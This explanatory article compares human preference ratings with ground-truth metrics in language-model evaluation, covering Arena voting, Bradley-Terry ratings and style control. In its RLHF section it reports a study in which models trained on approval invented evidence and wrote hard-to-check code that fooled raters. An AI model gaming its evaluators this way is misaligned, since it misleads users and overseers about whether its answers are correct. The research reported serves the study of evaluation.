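# Ground-Truth Metrics as a Complement to Human Preference Scores in Language Model Evaluation

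## What preference scores and ground-truth metrics measure

Most evaluations of language models use one of two kinds of measure. A preference score is calculated from people's overall judgements of answers. A ground-truth metric compares an answer with something the evaluator treats as correct, such as a source document, an answer key or a set of software tests, regardless of whether anyone likes the answer. An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot's reply about a painkiller may be clear and friendly but give the wrong dose, and a reader who doesn't look the dose up will probably score it well.

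### Ratings and votes

For the simplest preference score, people rate an answer, usually from 1 to 5, and the evaluator averages their ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected four such ratings per answer and let the raters decide what counted as quality.

The alternative is the pairwise vote, in which one person chooses between two answers to the same prompt. Arena, a public site, collects these votes from visitors who compare answers from two unnamed models. Its founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they could not easily hold so many users to one grading standard. Two people might score the same answer differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

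Both forms became standard because open-ended requests have no single correct answer. Ten people asked for a toast to a retiring colleague may write ten decent toasts that share hardly a phrase. A program that compared each of them with one toast written in advance would give most of them low scores. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, name dialogue and creative writing as tasks of this sort. Hosking and colleagues add that model answers now often surpass the example answers in older datasets, and when they do, closeness to the example no longer indicates quality.

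Preferences between two answers also seem more stable over time than absolute verdicts. Arena's voters have four options: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. Voting "both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because the voter must decide whether either answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The voting log contained no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues had to use difficulty tags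 to control for harder questions, but the rise also appeared on easy English prompts. The same absolute rating may therefore have meant different things in 2023 and 2024.

### From votes to a rating

Leaderboards commonly turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo's work of 1929 and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In its simplest form, a competitor's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A language model with strength 16 should beat one with strength 9 in 16 votes out of 25, or 64%.

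Published ratings usually put these strengths on a logarithmic scale familiar from chess, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A leads by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. So A wins about 64% of votes, the same share as when the two strengths are 16 and 9. A 200-point lead gives 76%.

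A real pair comes close to the example. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from the research organisation that then ran the site, listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude-2.1 at 1118. Only one model in the post's table, another version of GPT-4, stood between them, and by the formula voters would still have preferred the lower model's answer more than a third of the time. (LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.)

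A program computes the ratings by finding the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits a player who improves better than a model that stays the same, and LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry ratings in December 2023. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses Bradley-Terry and counts only votes cast before the models' names appear.

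Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so the ratings do not measure whether the models as a group are good or bad. If every model gives the same wrong date for a treaty, the error does not affect the votes between them.

The Bradley-Terry model also puts all competitors into one consistent order, and Fang and colleagues point out that it breaks down where preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Daynauth and colleagues looked for this problem in Arena data on 57 models. They took sets of three models in which most voters preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept it in 77% of the sets, and the Elo ranking in 68%. Chance may explain much of the disagreement in the other sets, since a statistical test found no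 significant inconsistency in the underlying votes.

A more basic limit is that a rating doesn't include the rater's reasons. Hosking and colleagues argue that a single overall score hides the trade-offs raters made, and that raters look for shortcuts. Raters can judge fluency at a glance, but they have to look up a date to find out that it is false, so they are more likely to miss that kind of error.

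### Four kinds of ground-truth metric

Ground truth is the source, answer, test or expert standard that an evaluation treats as correct. Chiang and colleagues (2024) called fixed question sets with a ground truth the most common way to evaluate language models, partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. But they also noted that the questions are rarely open-ended and can leak into training data, and that a definitive ground truth is hard or impossible to establish for many complex tasks.

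Comparing an answer with a reference is like marking a pub quiz. The host has written "Canberra" on a card in advance, as the reference, and a team's answer either matches it or does not. For longer texts, a program may instead count shared words, which is a crude method. "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" and "The museum opens at ten on Sundays" share six of their seven words but give different opening times. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of factuality evaluation, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn that even metrics designed to compare meaning can give high scores to false statements. Word overlap is also flawed as a training target. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts that models trained this way learned to produce clumsy text that scored well.

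In claim checking, an evaluator splits a model's answer into atomic claims (short statements that carry one piece of information each) and checks each one against an evidence source such as Wikipedia. The verdict on a claim might be "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive". Because this method doesn't need an answer written in advance, two accounts of the same event can both pass even if every sentence differs.

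A program can run tests on computer code. For example, tests of a spreadsheet formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit might check whether 100 gives 212 and 0 gives 32, regardless of how the formula looks. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, so a formula that worked only for 100 and 0 would pass both.

When judging an answer takes expertise, evaluators use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, that an answer to a particular prompt should meet. A driving examiner's rubric, for example, covers whether the driver checks the mirrors, but not whether the driver is pleasant to talk to. Arena's founders could not set one grading standard for every prompt that visitors might type. Experts avoid that problem by writing a separate list for each prompt, but this takes a lot of their time, and someone still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

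### Precision, recall and F1

Ground-truth metrics often count both incorrect statements and omissions. Suppose a model is asked which countries border Switzerland, and the reference answer is Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. If the model answers France, Germany, Italy and Belgium, it wrongly includes Belgium and omits Austria and Liechtenstein.

Precision is the share of what the model gave that is correct, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of what it should have given that it did give, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

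$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that replied only "France" would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33. A model can easily raise its precision by saying very little, so a precision figure for a long answer should come with some measure of how much the answer covered.

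Measuring recall requires a complete list of what belongs in the answer. This list is easy to make for a question like "Which countries border Switzerland?", but for "Tell me about Marie Curie" someone has to decide which facts a good answer must include, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

### Agreement between raters, and judge models

Where people apply the standard, evaluators want to know whether two of them would reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two raters who mark nearly everything "correct" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

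$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Take two raters who each check the same 100 answers:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: correct** | 84 | 6 |
| **Rater A: wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 88 of 100 answers, so $P_o$ is 0.88. Each marks 90% of the answers correct and 10% wrong, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If each rater had marked half the answers correct, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76, so kappas from datasets with very different error rates are hard to compare.

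Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, a related chance-corrected statistic, to measure agreement among crowdworkers who labelled errors in model answers. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. They attributed the gap partly to effort, because checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Even high agreement would not show that the labels were correct, since two raters can make the same mistake.

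Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluations now use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes judge models as a scalable way to approximate human preferences and gives the example of GPT-4 grading answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. A judge model that picks the answer people would probably like approximates a preference score. The same model becomes part of a ground-truth metric when it is given a reference, a source or a rubric and told to check the answer against it, so the label "graded by AI" can refer to either kind of evaluation.

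The reliability of such a judge depends on the task. Gehrmann tested several judge models on whether summaries of news articles were attributable to the article, using 7,793 examples that people had already labelled. A smaller model trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for the best judge model. Two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters, but neither matched the human labels as well as the specialised model did. Those are 2025 models, and Gehrmann cites other work from the same year in which judge models outperformed specialised ones, so even in 2025 it was unclear which kind was better.

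### What "objective" can mean

Ground-truth metrics are objective in the limited sense that the evaluator sets a criterion in advance that does not depend on what a rater likes. For example, a quiz team that names Canberra as Australia's capital earns the point even if the host dislikes the team.

People still choose the source, write the reference and pick the criteria, and they can do so badly. If the writer of the museum reference copied last winter's timetable, a correct answer will be marked wrong. If the doctors who write a rubric give no credit for plain language, an answer that no patient could follow may earn full marks. Gehrmann observes that no single objective number can represent the value of a generated text, and that good metrics tend to measure one narrow, clearly defined quality so that a score means the same thing across organisations. Any one metric will therefore leave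 out much of what readers want from an answer.

An evaluator who compares a ground-truth metric with a preference score can ask what the metric captured that the preference score did not, and what the metric itself failed to capture.

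## Experiments that compared human ratings with known errors

To find out how many errors raters miss, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. They can carefully check a batch of answers themselves, plant mistakes in good answers, or use questions that come with an answer key. By 2025 researchers had tried all three methods, and each time raters missed a substantial share of the errors.

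### How much each kind of error lowers a score

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know which faults a single quality score reflects. They began with ten kinds of error that would count against almost any answer. An answer might refuse a reasonable request, go off topic, ignore the requested format, repeat itself, contradict itself, misreport something in the request, or get a fact wrong. It might also be harmful, have bad grammar, or offer to do something a chatbot can't, such as make a phone call.

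The prompts came from three datasets: news articles to summarise, Amazon product specifications to turn into descriptions, and how-to questions from the website WikiHow. Four models from 2023 responded to them, and their responses and the human-written references made up 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers marked each kind of error as present or absent, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A different group rated quality from 1 to 5, based on how happy they would be with each text as users. Using separate groups mattered because when the error checkers also gave an overall score, it tracked the errors more closely than the other group's scores did.

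Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each kind of error cost, using an equation of the form

$$\text{score} \approx b - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2 - \dots - w_{10}x_{10}$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the checkers marked the first kind of error and 0 otherwise, $w_1$ is the number of points that error deducts, and $b$ is the expected score of a text with no errors. The researchers found the weights with Lasso regression, which minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. A kind of error that barely improves the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero.

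Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, while getting a fact wrong or misreporting the request lowered them far less. The four types with no weight were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of texts, so this result doesn't show that raters forgive harmful or ungrammatical answers.

Why did factual errors cost so little? The people giving the scores may have noticed false statements and not minded, or they may not have noticed them. Failing to notice seems likelier, because people say they care about truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies, and no other value reached a quarter. (People meant different things by it, though. Some wanted sources, some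 wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.)

The raters also worked fast. The error checkers earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical checker spent less than three minutes looking for ten kinds of error in two texts. The people giving overall scores earned 30 pence a pair and spent about half as long.

The regression may also understate how much a factual error lowers a text's score, because the crowdworkers who marked the errors may have missed some. If they missed many, some texts labeled accurate contained false statements, which would shrink the difference in score between "accurate" and "inaccurate" texts.

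A check on the raters' attention gave another reason to doubt those marks. Hosking and colleagues occasionally swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt, so a question about pruning roses might be followed by a correct explanation of how to descale a kettle. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are still true. Raters scored the swapped answer below the other one in the pair over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But the error checkers also marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped answers, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

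Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick first impression and then see errors in answers they already dislike. If so, adding a separate question about accuracy won't solve the problem, because raters' replies will partly reflect how much they liked the answer.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Because first impressions depend on tone, Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied it in a second study. They generated 1,500 new answers from the same three datasets, giving the model an extra instruction that raters never saw. In one version, they told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. In another, they told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. In two more, they asked for simple or complex language.

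An instruction like this might change both how many errors an answer contains and how many of them people notice. The researchers therefore labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Excluding refusals, the share of answers with a factual error was as follows.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' figure | Authors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
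| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers but the least accurate according to the authors. In cautious answers, crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the authors did, but in assertive answers they marked only about one for every eleven the authors marked. The same pattern held for misreported requests, where the rates for assertive answers were 2.6% from crowdworkers and 19.3% from the authors. Complex language had no such effect on the crowdworkers' error counts.

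These samples are small. If the 300 examples were divided evenly, each instruction had about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. So it is doubtful that assertive instructions made the models less accurate. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is about 13 answers in 60, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Cautious answers probably did contain fewer errors, if only because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

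Assertiveness is therefore a confounder, meaning something other than accuracy that shifts people's judgements of accuracy. More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Hosking and colleagues could not say whether people score answers higher because they sound assertive, or whether better answers tend to sound more assertive.

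The study has other weaknesses. The models date from 2023, and the raters were crowdworkers paid by the piece. The "experts" were the authors, who conceded that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Because they expected crowdworkers to miss errors in confident text, they may have searched it a little harder.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested raters on planted errors. They had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted false statements into one of them by hand. Three non-expert raters compared each pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all judgements. When raters chose, they did much better than chance, so votes on factual answers carry some information about facts.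 But they still preferred the answer with planted errors in about 19% of all judgements.

The evidence on hedging, where a writer adds "I think" or "I'm not certain", is more mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found that people clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, and that they were less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo was. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also reports that people who rate text for training are biased against uncertain wording, and traces models' overconfidence to that training. But in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people graded answers to questions, and hedged wording made no real difference to their grades.

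Differences in the raters' tasks may explain the disagreement. Someone grading an answer as right or wrong only has to check whether it is correct, while someone choosing the more helpful of two answers may reasonably mark an answer down for hedging. The task of the error checkers in the assertiveness study was somewhere in between, since they had to judge facts but also look for six other kinds of error in each text.

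### Training a model on approval

If raters penalize errors less when they are stated confidently, a model trained on their ratings might learn to make its errors more convincing. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this problem. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. They called this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

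In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF, on two tasks with an answer key.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

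The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The model's program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

These raters were better than most evaluations can expect to get. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues gave everyone a practice round, dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters did not know which version of the model they were judging.

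The training used three rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human ratings to learn from, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This resembled how raters had checked programs in a pilot, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. In the main study, this reward correlated more strongly with raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

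| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Raters also became less accurate overall. In the version of the reading task that used people's verdicts, their error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance.

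The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained version of the model as the other version. Readers used their full three minutes for both, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent, with plausible statistics or quotations chosen to support them. In the programming task, the trained model's code was more tangled, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on a handful of tests, which it passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program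 for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers instead of for approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, not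 for being correct.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Arena votes. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

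They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues said the omission was deliberate because busy human judges also lack full information. That is a fair point about human judges, but their paper did not mention it and presented the setup as standard.

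There is now much less reason to think that ordinary RLHF produces the large effects in the table. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their criticism hardly affects the findings about raters. The raters did have the passage in the reading task. Even before the model had any training on approval, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers in that task and about 30% of the wrong programs, and they accepted more when the arguments became more polished.

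### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation, like a confident tone, can make an answer look reliable to someone who doesn't check it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) studied this in a part of Arena where models search the web and link to their sources. Over seven weeks, users cast more than 12,000 votes on 13 models and tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

That would be fine if the citations supported the claims. To find out, Miroyan and colleagues had language models check each claim in about 800 conversations against its cited page and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley-Terry model to see which types of citation were associated with winning votes.

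Voters gave nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as for citations that supported the claim (0.29). On the usual logistic scale, a one-unit advantage in either type, in normalised units, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard for a voter to catch without opening the link and reading closely. Some led to pages on a loosely related subject, and others to pages that almost supported the claim.

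The result is a correlation. Answers with many citations may also be longer or more thorough, and length is itself associated with more votes. The labels came from language models, which make mistakes. Voters paid some attention to sources, since answers that linked to Wikipedia got slightly fewer votes when the number of citations was held constant. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about current events.

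They also ran a test with the citations hidden. In Arena's general section, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search competed against the same model without it. Across 544 votes, voters showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a specific fact. So votes can reflect better information even when no links are shown. Voters may not have been responding to accuracy, though, because the model with search also tended to give more exact dates, names and figures, which look convincing whether or not they are right.

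Miroyan and colleagues also checked the votes against expert judgement. Three experts compared 100 pairs of answers and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time. Random voting would have given 50%, so the votes were clearly not random. Some of the disagreement must come from voters who missed an error, and some from differences in taste or from experts having to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. The 32% disagreement rate therefore can't be read as the voters' error rate, and it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

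### Ways to help raters

Hosking and colleagues suggested that training raters, paying them for good work, or combining several people's judgements might solve part of the problem. The raters in the RLHF experiment had a practice round and a bonus for correct verdicts, but they still approved many wrong answers. Training and pay may well help, but they weren't enough when raters had three minutes per question.

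Adding more raters helps only if each of them is right more often than not. If three raters each have an independent 30% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, a majority will approve it about 22% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, as in the reading task after training, a majority will approve it about 72% of the time, which is worse than using a single rater.

Giving raters more time is probably the most dependable remedy. The answer key for the reading task came from people with no time limit, so researchers already rely on unhurried readers for correct answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their experiment can't show how many minutes would have been enough. Rating time also makes human evaluation expensive, and their study took 150 hours of rating even with its short limits.

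A cheaper step is to ask raters to look for specific errors before they give an overall score. In the first study by Hosking and colleagues, this made the scores more closely related to the errors raters found, but it can't correct for errors they missed.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to use while checking facts in model answers. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust in it was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

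An evaluator could also use a judge model to check answers, though judge models need help too. Findeis and colleagues found that, on their pairs with planted errors, GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the accurate answer only 63% of the time. Adding a claim-checking tool that searched the web raised this to 81%. A more detailed prompt that had the model write its own answer first reached 78% without the tool and only 80% with it.

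Judge models also have weaknesses. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that judge models gave hedged answers lower ratings in the test where hedging did not affect human graders' ratings. An evaluator who replaced people with a model to reduce the bias toward confident writing could increase it instead. Jain and colleagues used a judge model's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either alone.

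## Correcting votes for length, formatting and tone

Helping people check facts takes time and money. Leaving their votes as they are and correcting the ratings afterwards is cheaper. If longer answers tend to win, a statistician can estimate that advantage and subtract it. Arena first published ratings corrected for length and formatting in August 2024, and other leaderboards now use similar methods. The correction moves many models up or down, but it doesn't involve checking whether any answer is true.

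### How Arena collects votes

Arena began as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. The site picks two models to answer each prompt and hides their names until after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting. By May 2026, the site had more than 5 million votes, according to Arena's *Multimodal Max* (2026).

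Arena's visitors can ask whatever they want, so their votes cover a wider range of requests than a fixed set of questions could. But a high rank is good publicity, which gives companies a reason to build models that appeal to those visitors in particular.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an Arena rating of 1417. That rating was higher than GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the model on Arena was not the one Meta had released. In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators called their version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the customized model's matchups and promised to add the released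 version.

The customised version of Llama 4 had ranked second. The Decoder reported that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview summarised by The Decoder that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

Arena's correction for length and formatting moved the customised version only from second place to fifth, a small part of the 30-place difference between the two versions. Either the customised version gave better answers in other ways, or voters liked something about it that the correction didn't adjust for, such as its tone.

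Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because some versions score above their true level by chance. To see how much luck matters, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which they could use for training. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

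Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the two copies' scores were within the margin of error. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but Arena pointed out that these depended on the assumed variation between versions.

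Arena is probably right that luck plays a small part. But picking the top-scoring version of a model raises the score even without luck, because versions differ in how much voters like them. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but it does so only to the extent that voters can tell which answers are best.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the correction, which it calls style control. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the two models' ratings alone. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in token length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

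A program first expresses each difference as a share of the two answers' total. For length, this is

$$d = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, $d$ is about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, $d$ is about 0.33, even though the gap is again 20 tokens. The program then rescales these numbers so that one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much the differences vary. It uses the results, $z_1$ to $z_4$, in the following formula:

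$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly one style feature goes with winning. The program fits the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s together, in the same way as ordinary ratings. It can separate length from strength because the same model writes the longer answer in some matchups and the shorter in others. If models win more often when their answer is longer, length gets a positive coefficient. A model's corrected rating comes from its $\beta$ alone, so it predicts how votes would go if both answers had the same length and formatting.

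In the 2024 data, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. By the formula, being one standard deviation longer raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, a gain of about 43 points on Arena's rating scale. The same advantage in all three formatting features together adds about 13 points.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Length accounts for 43 of those points. The corrected lead is 27 points, so A should win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length.

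The correction changed some ranks a great deal, both overall and on prompts that LMSYS classed as hard. (Models can share a rank.)

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Many users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude models they found more capable. The corrected ranking fits their impression better, though that is weak evidence that the correction is right.

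*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a forerunner of this method to correct a judge model's verdicts, predicting what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. This raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking is itself a preference score, so the improvement shows closer agreement with voters, not with the facts. Scale AI, a data company with its own leaderboard, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

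### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Cheerful answers did better, with a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone, compared with −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Length still had a much larger coefficient, at 0.238. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis had a coefficient of almost zero, so they didn't seem to win votes after accounting for tone, length and formatting. Grok-3 and the customised Maverick fell in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

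Responses with a very negative tone beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for a model that complies.

Tone is hard to separate from content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a reply to a trick question, which asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model correctly replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. A model that often corrects false assumptions may therefore sound negative and lose votes for it. Correcting for tone would help that model, but would give the same help to a model that was curt and wrong.

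### Why a corrected rating doesn't measure correctness

Style control is harder to interpret if length and formatting are related to quality, and LMSYS acknowledges that they may be. For example, when a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is also more likely to be right. Subtracting the advantage of length then removes some of the credit for being right.

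The votes can't be used to determine how often this happens because they are observational, and nobody randomly assigned answers to be long or short. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason. A trial could show voters the same text with and without headers and bold type, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting.

The correction also doesn't account for errors that voters miss. Suppose two answers about a painkiller have the same length, formatting and tone, but one gives the wrong dose. Every style difference is zero, so if the voter picks the one with the wrong dose, the vote counts in full. The correction also doesn't adjust for assertive wording, which was associated with missed errors in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. Arena has since produced a separate ranking that adds fact checks to the votes.

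### Testing the correction against benchmarks

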